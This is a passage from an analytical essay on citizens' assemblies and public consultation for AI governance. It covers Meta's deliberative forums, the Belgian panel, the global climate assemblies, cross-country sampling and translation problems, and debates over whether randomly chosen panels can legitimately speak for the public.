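The full comparison covers 36 proposals in four countries, and 30 of the 144 results were significant. About seven would have been significant by chance if deliberation had no effect, so any single result deserves some caution. The results for the two proposals on past conversations are more convincing, because each proposal's estimated effect has the same sign in all four countries. Each country's participants deliberated separately, so this is close to repeating an assembly with new members. On the third proposal, the effects in Brazil and Germany have opposite signs. Average support fell among participants in both countries, but in Germany it fell further in the control group than among participants.

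The control group is an imperfect baseline because people dropped out of the two groups at different rates. Of those assigned to the control group, 74 percent completed the second survey, nearly twice the share of invited people who deliberated. In Germany, the people who turned up already differed from the control group on several questions. The largest effect in Germany was a 1.0-point increase in support for chatbots that rely mainly on information from organisations in the user's own country. Participants started 0.7 points below the control group on that question, so some of the increase may come from a chance difference that later faded.

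Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say that the weighted results generalise to each country. But about 60 percent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while a Pew survey that summer found that 18 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The two questions were not identical, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. YouGov weighted the American sample by age, gender, education and race, which could not correct for an unusual interest in chatbots within those groups.

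Later forums have considered newer products, such as AI glasses, which 319 Americans discussed in November 2025 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55 to 73 percent, and support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 36 to 24 percent. These figures do not subtract changes in the control group. Some other shifts came from people who had previously had no opinion. Support for letting people decide how to use the glasses in public, for example, rose by 9 points as the share without an opinion fell by 9 points, and the average rating did not change significantly.

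The same month, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India participated. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if, for example, the user had to approve the final action. They also preferred that agents ask users about their cultural norms rather than guess. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

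### Do members learn enough?

Chang and colleagues tested participants' knowledge with five questions that the briefing materials answered. The share of Americans who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or state something false as if it were true, rose from 34 to 50 percent. But only 24 percent could identify the kind of data used to train language models, up from 20 percent. Brazilians did slightly worse on a question about how chatbots work after the weekend than before it.

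A person can object to a chatbot secretly using past conversations without understanding training data. The proposal about deleting those conversations is harder to judge, because deleting a conversation from the user's history does not remove what a model has already learned from it. A participant who did not know this might have overestimated the protection that a delete button provides.

The Belgian organisers left out explanations of how AI works because they saw the members' expertise as social and human rather than technological, and because they wanted to avoid conclusions that would quickly become obsolete. The members watched demonstrations of 15 applications and put questions to experts, but Petit and Oleart observed that early discussions lacked a shared understanding of what AI was. When the panel voted on its message about the economy, one member said that they did not yet know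 enough to treat the subject separately, and another added that it was logical for them to have little to say about it.

A European Commission panel on virtual worlds in 2023 had similar problems. Experts answered the members' first questions only after the initial deliberations, and a theatre troupe gave comic answers alongside theirs. One member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse at the last of the three sessions.

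### Who picks the experts and frames the question?

More than 40 experts contributed to the Belgian panel. Petit and Oleart found that most came from universities, consultancies and business, and that trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. An employee of Microsoft sat on the oversight committee, and the suggested reading included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. Organisers concerned about how critical the members were of AI also changed the choice of experts for the final weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

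That change makes it hard to interpret the panel's before-and-after survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Yet in their report, the members warned of a threat to many professions. They may have become less worried because they learned more, or because the experts they heard at the end were more favourable to AI. The survey also had no control group.

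Participants in Meta's forums also became more positive about AI. In all ten national groups between 2023 and 2025, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose during the forum, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Meta sells AI products, and Belgium's government wanted Europe to adopt the technology, so both sponsors had an interest in this result. They did not necessarily engineer it, since people often become less afraid of something once they have learned about it. An organiser could test the influence of the experts by randomly assigning some small groups to a panel chosen by AI companies and others to a panel chosen by the companies' critics. If both became equally positive, the choice of experts would be unlikely to explain the change.

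Outside reviewers can check briefing materials for balance and accuracy, as academics and organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, did for the joint forum on agents. But balanced materials do not correct a question with too much assumed in its wording. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), participants in Meta's 2024 forum considered how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which presupposed that agents should do so. Similarly, the Belgian panel considered how AI should develop in Europe, which left little room to ask whether some uses should be developed at all.

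The language of a discussion can also deter people from joining it. At a March 2026 workshop on citizens' involvement in United Nations talks on AI, Connected by Data (2026) recorded complaints that technical terms alienate communities. Participants also said that treating AI as a matter for computer specialists discourages people who work in fields such as education and labour.

In Brussels, a committee of people from research, government, business and civil society helps find experts for the current assembly. It will also comment on the members' draft proposals. This could catch factual errors, but it gives the experts a second chance to influence the result. The Danish practice of letting members help choose the experts is a good safeguard. It works best when members start from a varied list, because people new to a subject may not know which critics are missing.

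### Can the conclusions guide a model?

The Belgian members chose their own themes and wrote their own text, but the organisers asked for a broad vision rather than recommendations. "AI must help people without replacing them" gives a developer almost no guidance on whether a chatbot should refuse, suggest ways to retrain the staff, or simply help when an employer asks it to plan redundancies.

Meta's forums produced more usable results because the organisers had written specific proposals. For example, a developer could act on the preference about past conversations by asking for permission and adding a delete button. But participants could only rate the proposals they were given. In the 2023 proposals on contested topics, the organisers assumed that a chatbot would set out the trade-offs and asked whose perspectives it should draw on. In the abortion example, the results might help a developer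 write response A, but they would not show whether people preferred A to the direct opinion in response B.

Organisers could combine the two approaches by holding two rounds. In the first, members would identify the problems and draft general principles. Staff would then turn these into sample responses to difficult questions, including some on which the principles conflict. In the second, members would choose between the responses and correct any that misrepresented what they meant. This would take longer than a weekend, but six days, as in Belgium, might be enough for a narrow topic.

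### Who has to answer the recommendations?

A government that sponsors an assembly may be able to change the law, and voters can hold it responsible for ignoring the result, but it needs authority over the subject. Belgium held the Council presidency for only six months and could not amend the AI Act alone. The ministry promised to pass the panel's work to political leaders, and the members asked those leaders to follow it up. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* (2024) describes an event on 25 May 2024 where politicians and technology companies discussed the results. Petit and Oleart concluded that the organisers had never designed the results to serve a concrete policy objective. In Taiwan, by contrast, the deliberation concerned measures that the national legislature could pass within months.

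A company can often act faster. Meta could change how its chatbot uses past conversations without asking a parliament, but forum participants had no formal way to make it do so. Democracy Technologies describes the forums as part of Meta's efforts to bring outsiders into its decision-making. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says Meta publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can benefit. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect, but contains no commitment to adopt the participants' conclusions or explain any rejections. Six companies were involved, so each can also leave it to the others to respond.

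The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants a global assembly on the pace of AI development to be independent of both AI companies and national governments (Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). Independence would protect the choice of questions and experts, but someone with power would still have to act on the conclusions. A company could let an independent body run the assembly and remain responsible for acting on its recommendations. It could promise beforehand to reply to each one by a fixed date, saying what it will change and why it rejects any proposal. OpenAI partly did this in 2025, when it explained why it had not adopted two popular proposals from its public consultation.

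## How can contributors be sampled across countries, languages and people without internet access?

A global assembly on AI would need members from the whole world, but nobody has a list of the world's adults to sample from. The United Nations publishes population estimates without names, and some countries have gone decades without a census. Organisers can choose places at random and then look for people in each one. They can also use people already signed up with an online survey company, which is much quicker but leaves out everyone who is offline.

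### Who is offline

The UN agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 76 percent of the world's population, or 6.3 billion people, use the internet and 2 billion do not.

| Better-connected group | Share online | Less-connected group | Share online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 79% | Women | 74% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% | Everyone else | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% | Rural residents | 63% |
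| High-income countries | 93% | Low-income countries | 32% |

Worldwide, the gender gap in internet use barely skews a sample, because about 48 percent of internet users are women. The gap between rich and poor countries matters much more. Leaving out offline people causes an error equal to their share of the population multiplied by the difference between their opinions and those of people online. If 60 percent of people online and 40 percent of people offline wanted a chatbot to give direct medical advice, a survey of internet users would overstate the world's support by about 5 points. In a low-income country, it would overstate support by almost 14 points, showing a clear majority in favor when the true figure was 46 percent.

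Weighting can't replace the answers of people who are offline, because people from the same group who are online may live differently. The older rural women who are online, for example, may be teachers or shopkeepers. Phone calls would reach some people who are offline, since 57 percent of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

Participants in an online study also have to belong to a survey platform, understand the language and have time to spare. OpenAI's 19-country study required its participants to read English. Suppose that of every 1,000 adults in a poor country, 320 are online, 100 read English and 150 have a free hour. If these traits were unrelated, only about 5 people would have all three. But the traits often go together, so as many as 100 could qualify, though most of them might be graduates with office jobs.

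### Online panels in many countries

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes a regular worldwide consultation on AI, in which participants answer questions and vote online for 15 to 60 minutes. Prolific recruits about 1,000 people for each round. According to an article on Prolific's website, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), the company groups countries into regions and gives each region places in proportion to its population. Southeast Asia, with 8.5 percent of the world's population, gets about 85 places. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has many members, but where it has few, it accepts anyone in the region on a first-come, first-served basis.

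Grouping countries gives each region enough participants for a rough estimate, even if most of its countries are too small to have more than one or two. But a region can have the right number of participants overall and too many from some of its countries. Suppose 90 percent of a region's people live in a large country and 10 percent in a small one, but the small country supplies 70 of the region's 100 participants because more of its people have joined Prolific. If 60 percent of people in the large country and 30 percent in the small one prefer response X, true support in the region is 57 percent, but the survey estimate will be 39 percent.

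*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) measured such mismatches in seven rounds of Global Dialogues, each with participants from roughly 55 to 65 countries. The index is based on a standard measure of distance between two distributions. If $s_i$ is a group's share of the sample and $q_i$ its share of the world's population, the score is

$$1-\frac12\sum_i|s_i-q_i|.$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0.8 means a fifth of the places would have to move to other groups. Global Dialogues scored above 0.97 on gender and about 0.83 on continent, but only 0.34 on combinations of country, gender and age.

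No sample of 1,000 could score close to 1 on so many combinations. If the world consisted of 1,000 groups of equal size, even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 people would score only 0.63, because it would miss many of the groups. Still, Prolific's description of the sample as "genuinely globally representative" is hard to defend. Banks reports that about half of people in the first three rounds used AI daily by choice. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each had roughly a billion monthly users by mid-2026. Even if nobody used more than one of them, little more than a third of the world's population would be using them at least once a month. Other chatbots would add to that total, but probably not enough for daily use worldwide to match the sample's.

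The 3,603 annotators in Meta's Community Alignment dataset come from five countries, none of them in Africa or East Asia. Together, these countries have about 26 percent of the world's population.

People from the same country tend to think more alike than people from different countries, so each additional Italian adds less to a picture of the world than someone from a new country would. If $n$ people come in equal numbers from several countries, with $m$ from each, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in opinion lies between countries, the effective sample size for the world is

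$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, a Global Dialogues round with 1,000 people from 60 countries is about as informative as 390 people drawn at random from the whole world, while the 3,603 Community Alignment annotators are about as informative as 49. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes that organisers chose the countries at random, which neither project did. Community Alignment is much better for studying a single country because it has about 720 people per country on average, compared with 17 in Global Dialogues. For random samples of those sizes, the margins of error would be 4 and 24 percentage points.

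### Interviews in people's homes

Face-to-face surveys can include people who are offline or can't read. The World Values Survey, an academic study of moral, religious and political views, usually interviews at least 1,200 adults per country. Gallup, an American polling company, surveys about 1,000 adults in each of more than 140 countries, by phone in richer countries and in person in many poorer ones.

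In a typical face-to-face survey, statisticians first select districts at random, giving each a chance proportional to its population. Interviewers then follow a set route from a random starting point, visit homes at fixed intervals, and choose one adult in each home by a rule such as whose birthday comes next. This method requires population figures for the districts but no list of residents. Interviewers can't reach people in war zones, and some governments forbid certain questions.

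Analysts who combine equal-sized national samples into a world average have to weight them very unequally. If a country of 1.4 billion people and a country of 14 million each supply 1,000 interviews, each answer from the larger country has to count 100 times as much as one from the smaller. The 2,000 interviews then have an effective sample size of about 1,020 by Kish's formula.

Home interviews are too slow for testing each new model. A Global Dialogues round is faster, and Banks reports that it takes one to two weeks from writing the questions to preliminary results. Developers can also compare their models with existing surveys. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 models with World Values Survey answers from 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models appeared more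 secular or individualist than any society surveyed.

### Sharing 100 places among 193 countries

An assembly is too small to include a sample from every country. If organisers share out 100 places by population, each place represents about 83 million people. India, with 17.8 percent of the world's population, gets 18 places, the United States gets four and Germany gets one. Zambia (0.24 percent) and Belgium (0.15 percent) get none. Only about 40 of the 193 countries in the United Nations would have a member, depending on how the organisers round.

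A larger assembly would help medium-sized countries but not the smallest. Zambia would have two members in an assembly of 1,000. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would be entitled to a place only in an assembly of about 830,000. Giving every country one member would take 193 places, and Tuvalu would then have as many members as India.

A lottery of map locations gives small countries a chance without guaranteeing them a place. In 2021, the organisers of the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis drew 100 points from a NASA database of population density, according to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. They also capped the number of points to prevent populous countries from being overrepresented. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and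 five in the United States. These countries contain about 78 percent of the world's population. Singapore, with 0.07 percent, received a point, while Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, with more than 1 percent each, received none. Haiti and the Pacific islands also received none, although they are among the places most affected by climate change.

### From a point on the map to a person

Near each point, the organisers found a partner organisation, called a community host, to recruit four to six candidates from within 200 kilometres. This produced a pool of 675 people. A second lottery chose one person for each point, so that the 100 members together resembled the world's population in gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

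If hosts approach people at random, this method gives everyone a similar chance of joining the assembly, about one in 80 million. Someone with 40 million people within 200 kilometres is 40 times as likely to be near a chosen point as someone with 1 million, but also competes with 40 times as many people for the place. The two effects roughly cancel, as with the invitations to German towns.

But hosts often recruited people they knew. The rules called for at least two degrees of separation between host and member, yet some members had met their hosts at work or on language courses, and others called them friends. Curato and colleagues found practical reasons for this. Pandemic lockdowns kept hosts from knocking on doors, and some hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. One host in Latin America thought it too dangerous to recruit in the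 street. The 200-kilometre limit was also loose. A circle of that radius is larger than South Korea, so a host could recruit in a city even if the point had fallen on a distant village.

The assembly still met most of its demographic targets closely. Half the members were women, and 17 percent were 60 or over, compared with 18 percent of the world's population aged 15 and over. Members who had stayed in education until at least age 20 made up 21 percent, against a target of 16. As intended, about a third did not regard climate change as a global crisis. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions and little criticism of economic growth. Perhaps few members held such views, since a person can accept that the climate is changing without calling it a crisis. The evaluators also suspected that the experts had narrowed the discussion. An AI assembly with a quota for critics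 could likewise hear little criticism.

These criticisms deserve weight because they come from people sympathetic to the project. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her university was a founding partner. But the team mainly interviewed members from disadvantaged backgrounds, so its findings may not reflect other members' experiences.

The assembly met online, but its hosts could also bring in people without their own internet connection. The hosts arranged computers, data, transport and interpreters. Power cuts, poor connections and dangerous evening journeys still made participation harder for some members, who were expected to give 68 hours over 11 weeks.

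A second assembly, on food and climate, met for 42 hours between January and March 2026. Its 105 members came from 60 countries and territories, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. The organisation's report *The Civic Assembly* explains that the location lottery had to include at least 60 countries, capped the places for each country and UN region, and slightly favoured countries vulnerable to climate change. Each host was to find five to ten candidates before the demographic lottery. These rules ensured a wider spread of countries but made the chances of selection less equal between people in different countries.

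Taking part from home would have been expensive for many people. The ITU reports that the average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries uses 3.4 gigabytes a month. At about a gigabyte an hour, 42 hours of video calls would use as much data as that subscription does in a year.

| Method | People | Countries | Can people without internet take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 a round | About 55–65 | No |
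| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | No |
| World Values Survey | Usually at least 1,200 per country | 88 in *The Economist*'s comparison | Yes |
| Gallup's world survey | About 1,000 per country | More than 140 | Yes |
| Global assembly, 2021 | 100 | 49 | Yes, through a local host |
| Global assembly, 2026 | 105 | 60 | Yes, through a local host |

### Differences within countries

One member can't reflect the variety of a country. Ethiopia, where people speak more than 80 languages, had a single member in the 2021 assembly. Even when a country has several members, they might all come from cities or from the same language group.

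Worldwide quotas can also hide a skew within countries. An assembly could match the world's overall level of education with graduates from poor countries and people with little schooling from rich ones. Members from poor countries would then be unusually privileged at home, while those from rich countries would be unusually disadvantaged. To prevent this, organisers could set separate education quotas for groups of countries with similar incomes. They could also report how each member's schooling compares with the average in their own country.

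### Does a question mean the same thing in every language?

Global Dialogues offers its questions in seven languages, using machine translation and human editing. The 2021 assembly relied on English as a common language, with interpreters for members who didn't speak it. Curato and colleagues found that the translation was uneven and may have kept some members from expressing their views fully.

Even an accurate translation can change a question. English distinguishes "safety" from "security", but Spanish uses *seguridad* for both. If people are asked whether a chatbot should put *seguridad* first, one might think of dangerous medical advice and another of hackers. Researchers often check a translation by having someone else translate it back into English, but this could miss the problem because *seguridad* can correctly come back as "safety". Asking a few people to explain the question in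 their own words would be more likely to reveal it.

People may also use rating scales differently. Suppose average trust in chatbots is 8 out of 10 in one country and 6 in another. Researchers could describe the same imaginary chatbot to both groups and ask how trustworthy it is. If the first group rates it 7 and the second 5, the original difference probably reflects how people use the scale. The description, called an anchoring vignette, works only if both groups understand it the same way.

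Choosing between two responses avoids the problem with scales, but not the problem with translation. If response A reads naturally in Hindi and response B is clumsy, annotators may prefer A for its style. Cultural differences can matter even when the translation is good. In the abortion example, response A describes the main moral positions, but these differ between Ireland and Japan. Adapting the response to each country would make it more useful, but the two groups would then judge different texts.

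### One global assembly or many local ones

Landemore's call for a global assembly on the pace of AI development comes from a September 2026 essay written with Audrey Tang. They argue that AI companies and the American and Chinese governments could all gain from slowing down together, but each fears that the others will race ahead. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag, but any hunter who stops trusting the others can catch a hare alone. They argue that to keep cooperating, the companies and governments need a way to verify one another's conduct and a witness they all trust. The proposed assembly would be independent of the companies and governments and reflect humanity's diversity.

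Such an assembly would have to be acceptable to rival countries, which could disagree about how to allocate places. If 100 places were shared by population, China would have about 17 or 18 members and the United States four. Giving the two countries equal numbers might reassure both governments, but would make each American several times as likely to be selected as each Chinese citizen. Independence would also be difficult to protect in countries where hosts can't safely recruit strangers for a political event. Democracy Without Borders, an organisation that campaigns for global democracy, concludes that none of the problems with selection and language appears insurmountable. The 2021 assembly supports this conclusion for demographic balance, but not for random recruitment.

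Landemore's plan from the previous month would start faster. AI companies would first consult the public through their chatbots and produce a draft within months. People from around the world would then discuss it online, followed by local and national assemblies that would feed into a final global one. Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity, but suggests that later stages could correct the draft. Those stages would have to make up for the absence of people who distrust chatbots, who are also missing from Anthropic's interviews of Claude users.

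Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher on data governance, and Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemNext, have argued for local assemblies, which avoid many of the difficulties of a global sample. Organisers may have a usable address list, members can meet in person without internet access, and everyone may share a language. A city can also act on recommendations about AI in its own schools or public services. But it can't set the pace of AI development in another country, which is the problem Landemore and Tang want to address.

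Local assemblies can contribute to international decisions if they discuss the same questions. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, describes a "distributed dialogue" in which partners organise local discussions within a common framework and a global report combines the findings. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance, wants both community assemblies and global deliberation. Its July 2026 white paper proposes "docking points" to connect local assemblies with international institutions, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). In September the campaign was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold assemblies.

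The University of Sheffield has also launched a casebook of more than 80 public participation projects on AI, which involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries. Organisers can draw on the experience of these projects, but the participants aren't a representative sample of the world. If communities decide whether to hold an assembly, those with active civic groups and money will probably be overrepresented.

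Organisers could correct this by choosing 100 locations by lot and holding an assembly of 40 people near each one, instead of choosing one person from each location for a single global assembly. Suppose opinion splits evenly, a tenth of the variation lies between places, and discussion typically shifts a group's result by 8 points, as in the earlier example. The typical error in the worldwide result would fall from about 9 points with the single assembly to about 2 points with the 100 local ones. The local assemblies would cost far more, and organisers would still need to recruit fairly in each place.

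## Does resembling the public entitle a panel to speak for it?

Suppose organisers solved every problem of recruitment and assembled a panel of 40 that matched a country's adults on everything that mattered. After several weekends, 26 members vote that chatbots should never give an opinion on abortion, and 14 vote against. Some supporters of such panels would treat the result as the public's own decision. Their reasoning has three steps:

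1. The panel resembles the public.
2. People who resemble us judge as we would if we had heard the same evidence.
3. The panel's judgment therefore has our authority.

Real panels are small and most people decline to join them, so their resemblance to the public is always rough. Even if a panel resembled the public perfectly, we could still doubt whether its members would judge as the public would, and whether a judgment that matched the public's would count as the public's own.

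### Standing for people and acting for them

Pitkin's distinction between standing for people and acting for them explains the second doubt. A good sample shows what a population is like, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on that population's behalf. *Lottocracy Versus Democracy* (Rummens and Geenens, 2023) quotes Pitkin's view that resemblance cannot account for "authoritative action that is binding on the represented". Someone who shares all your tastes could probably order your dinner correctly, but they would need your consent to sign a lease in your name.

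Resemblance is still valuable in some circumstances. In a 1999 article, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge argued that shared identity matters most when a group has good reason to distrust outsiders, and when its interests are "uncrystallised", meaning that parties and campaigners have not yet turned them into clear positions. A representative then has no programme to follow and must rely on experience. Similarly, Anne Phillips argued in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that anyone can advocate an existing idea, but people whom politics has excluded may need to be present to work out what they want. She thought their presence made a good result more likely but did not guarantee it.

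Many questions about AI are uncrystallised in this sense. Few people have a settled position on whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, so the earlier warning about abusive partners might come only from someone who had lived with one. This is a reason to include such people, but it doesn't determine how many to include. Mansbridge argued that a discussion may need only enough members of a group to bring out its perspective, while a vote on conflicting interests requires members in proportion to the group's size. Having lived with an abusive partner also doesn't entitle someone to accept a compromise on behalf of everyone else who faces the same danger.

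### Following a panel that has changed its mind

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, separates two things people may mean when they say that panel members are "like us". One is that the members are ordinary citizens without hidden agendas, which she finds plausible. The other is that they share our interests, values and aims, which can't be true for everyone, because a panel that mirrors a divided country contains both sides of its disputes. If a panel votes 26 to 14 against letting chatbots give opinions on abortion, a person who wants those opinions resembles the 14 members in the minority but is still subject to the majority's rule.

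Lafont points out that nobody could trust the recommendations of both Planned Parenthood and the Pro-Life Action League. People who haven't heard which side won the panel's vote don't know which kind of recommendation they are being asked to trust. They can find out by reading the panel's reasons, but then they are relying on their own judgment instead of the panel's.

Panel members who change their minds during deliberation may no longer think like the people they are supposed to speak for. Lafont warns that such members could become "the ultimate usurpers", because their original resemblance to the public makes the difference hard to notice.

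In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) defines more exactly the blind deference she opposes. You defer blindly if you have no reason to expect the decision to match the one you would make on reflection. A voter who knows nothing about pensions does not defer blindly when she follows a party that shares her values. She would if she followed a panel only because it was likely to be correct, since a correct decision may still conflict with what she cares about.

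Lafont goes too far when she also claims that outsiders have no more reason to think the panel's majority shares their values than to think its minority does. If 65 percent of a representative panel supports a rule after hearing the evidence, a randomly chosen outsider who heard the same evidence would have had about a 65 percent chance of supporting it too. But most people also know something about their own views. Someone with firm religious convictions about abortion may be fairly sure she would have been in the other 35 percent. The panel's result therefore gives the least assurance to people who already know they hold a minority view.

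### Replies from defenders of panels

Fishkin replies that a society has to decide somehow, and that a government that follows ordinary polls also relies on a sample in which most people took no part. In a 2011 Deliberative Poll on Japanese pensions, support for individual investment accounts fell from 69 to 29 percent after participants had considered the risks. Fishkin thinks a government should heed the second figure. Organisers can publish the reasons for the change, so nobody has to accept the result blindly. He would eventually like a national Deliberation Day in which the whole electorate could take part.

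This is a good argument about which evidence a government should use, but it does not show that the panel itself is entitled to decide. A government that acts on the second figure still has to answer to voters.

Lafont also doubts that informing a panel can protect an uninformed public from manipulation. She discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal for a commission, partly representative of the people, to oversee criminal sentencing so that politicians could not exploit anger over a single crime. In her view, campaigns for the death penalty would fail in Europe because the public as a whole has settled the question. Informing only the commission would leave everyone else open to such campaigns.

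In a 2022 symposium on her book *Open Democracy*, Landemore, who would give lawmaking power to randomly chosen assemblies, wrote that voters must authorise the whole system by referendum. Citizens could also propose laws and demand votes on existing ones. Rummens and Geenens object that people can't give away control of future decisions in a single vote, and that repealing a law is slow and requires citizens to have followed what the assembly did. The first objection has less force against a system with continuing referendums. The second is more serious, since people who were too busy to join an assembly may also be too busy to monitor one.

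The philosopher Alexander Guerrero compares lotteries with elections as they actually work. He argues that voters who know little about what their representatives do can't hold them to account, and that wealthy interests can influence politicians who need money for campaigns. Members chosen by lot don't have to win re-election. Rummens and Geenens answer that it is unfair to compare real elections with an ideal lottery, since no modern country has tried governing by lot and scholars disagree about which system would be easier to capture. Guerrero's argument that politicians are less accountable than they seem weakens the case for elections, but it doesn't make a panel accountable.

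### Choosing and removing representatives

Elections let voters authorise particular people to act for them and later remove those people. Nobody outside a panel chose its members, and the panel disbands before anyone could dismiss them. Members are also free to say whatever they think. Rummens and Geenens, quoting Lafont, note that a woman on a panel has no duty to defend the views of women.

Panel members don't always see themselves as representatives. In the symposium on Landemore's book, the legal scholar Ethan Leib discussed how members of France's climate convention described their role. Thirty-five percent said they spoke only for themselves. Of the 150 members, 22 said they spoke for the public, 25 for people like themselves and 24 for a cause. Leib suggests having members swear an oath, as jurors do. An oath might make them take the public interest more seriously, but a promise to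 the public can't replace the public's permission.

In the handbook that contains Elstub and Khoban's chapter, Michael MacKenzie argues that critics should look at the system around an assembly instead of its individual members. For example, an elected chamber could scrutinise and reject the decisions of a chamber chosen by lot. In the same handbook, Pierre-Etienne Vandamme mentions a public right to recall an assembly, but points out that people value assemblies partly because members can change their minds without fear of punishment. If the public could dismiss members for departing from its current opinion, they might stop acting on what they had learned.

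An advisory panel avoids most of this difficulty because whoever acts on its advice remains responsible for the decision. Voters can remove a government that acts on the advice. An AI company's customers can leave and regulators may intervene, but people affected by a chatbot they don't use have no vote on who runs the company.

### An equal chance is different from equal influence

Defenders often say that lotteries distribute power equally, because everyone has the same chance of selection. If a country of 250 million adults chose 1,000 new people every year, each person would have about a one in 4,000 chance of serving during 60 years of adult life. Rummens and Geenens conclude that such a system would turn nearly everyone into powerless bystanders.

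A single vote in a national election also has very little chance of changing the result, but voters can increase their influence. They can persuade neighbours, join a party or threaten to withdraw their support, and politicians have a reason to respond. People not chosen by the lottery can still argue in public, but panel members have no electoral reason to listen.

An equal chance of being selected may be enough for annotators and survey participants, who only supply evidence of what a population prefers. But if a panel sets a binding rule, someone who has to live under it can complain that the panel may never have heard their objections.

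### A minority that keeps losing

A panel that matches the population exactly can still leave a minority with little power over the result. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5 percent of the population and has two of a panel's 40 seats. Both members want a rule that requires chatbots to describe their faith's teaching on abortion in its own terms. The rule needs 21 votes, so at least 19 of the other 38 members must support it. If each of those 38 independently has a 30 percent chance of supporting it, the rule has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. If the minority makes ten such proposals, it has a 93 percent chance of losing every vote.

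Doubling the minority's seats to four would raise its chance of winning a vote to only about 2 percent. Enlarging the panel would reduce the minority's chances. In a panel of 1,000, it would still be represented in proportion, with 50 members, but it would lose almost every vote because a small group is less likely to win by luck in a larger panel.

These figures do not account for members changing their minds during discussion. Two members who explain their faith well may persuade many of the others, which is the best argument for seating them. But Elstub and Khoban discuss a main criticism of assemblies, that representative selection does too little for the marginalised groups a policy harms most.

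A veto would protect the minority from rules it cannot accept, but would not help it pass the rules it wants. It would also give two unelected people considerable power. Suppose 30 percent of the minority opposes a rule that the rest support. If either of the minority's two panel members can block the rule, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one of them will want to. If ten groups can each block proposals, and each independently objects to a tenth of them, only about 35 percent of proposals will survive.

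Another option is to require consent from the group as a whole. The organisers could survey 200 of its members, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and adopt a proposed rule only if most accepted it. Unlike Anthropic's group-aware formula, such a survey would protect the minority even if its votes did not form a distinct cluster. Somebody would still have to decide which groups qualify and who belongs to them.

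Forty members of the minority could meet as a separate panel to hear evidence, disagree among themselves and write their own proposals, instead of only saying yes or no. Organisers would have to decide beforehand what happens if the two panels conflict. Sometimes they could divide the subject, so that the minority's panel decides how a chatbot describes the teaching of the minority's faith, while the general panel decides whether the chatbot may take a side on abortion. This would not work for a rule about criticising religion, which affects both believers and their critics.

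Elections can also leave a minority on the losing side for years, but Rummens and Geenens argue that a defeated party remains visible, keeps developing its arguments and can try again, whereas a panel dissolves once it has reported. Panel organisers can give dissenters some of the same opportunities by publishing their opinions and setting a date to reopen the question.

### When a company runs the panel

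Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation does not answer a real need for democratic legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that can create injustice, can cause moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the public bodies that already govern technology more democratic.

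*Power to the People?* (2022) supports participation but argues that democratic institutions and laws should settle some questions, and that using AI to enforce the law coercively requires a stronger form of legitimacy than participation can give. A company could not justify selling a facial recognition system to the police by saying that a panel of 40 had approved it.

The objection that a panel duplicates the work of a legislature is less convincing for chatbots. A legislature can set limits on what they say, but in many countries people would not want the government deciding how a chatbot discusses abortion, which leaves the decision to somebody at the company. A panel doesn't need the authority of the whole public to improve on a few employees deciding alone, as long as the company does not claim that the public made the decision. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*,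 Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks and mainly warn against dismissing it too early.

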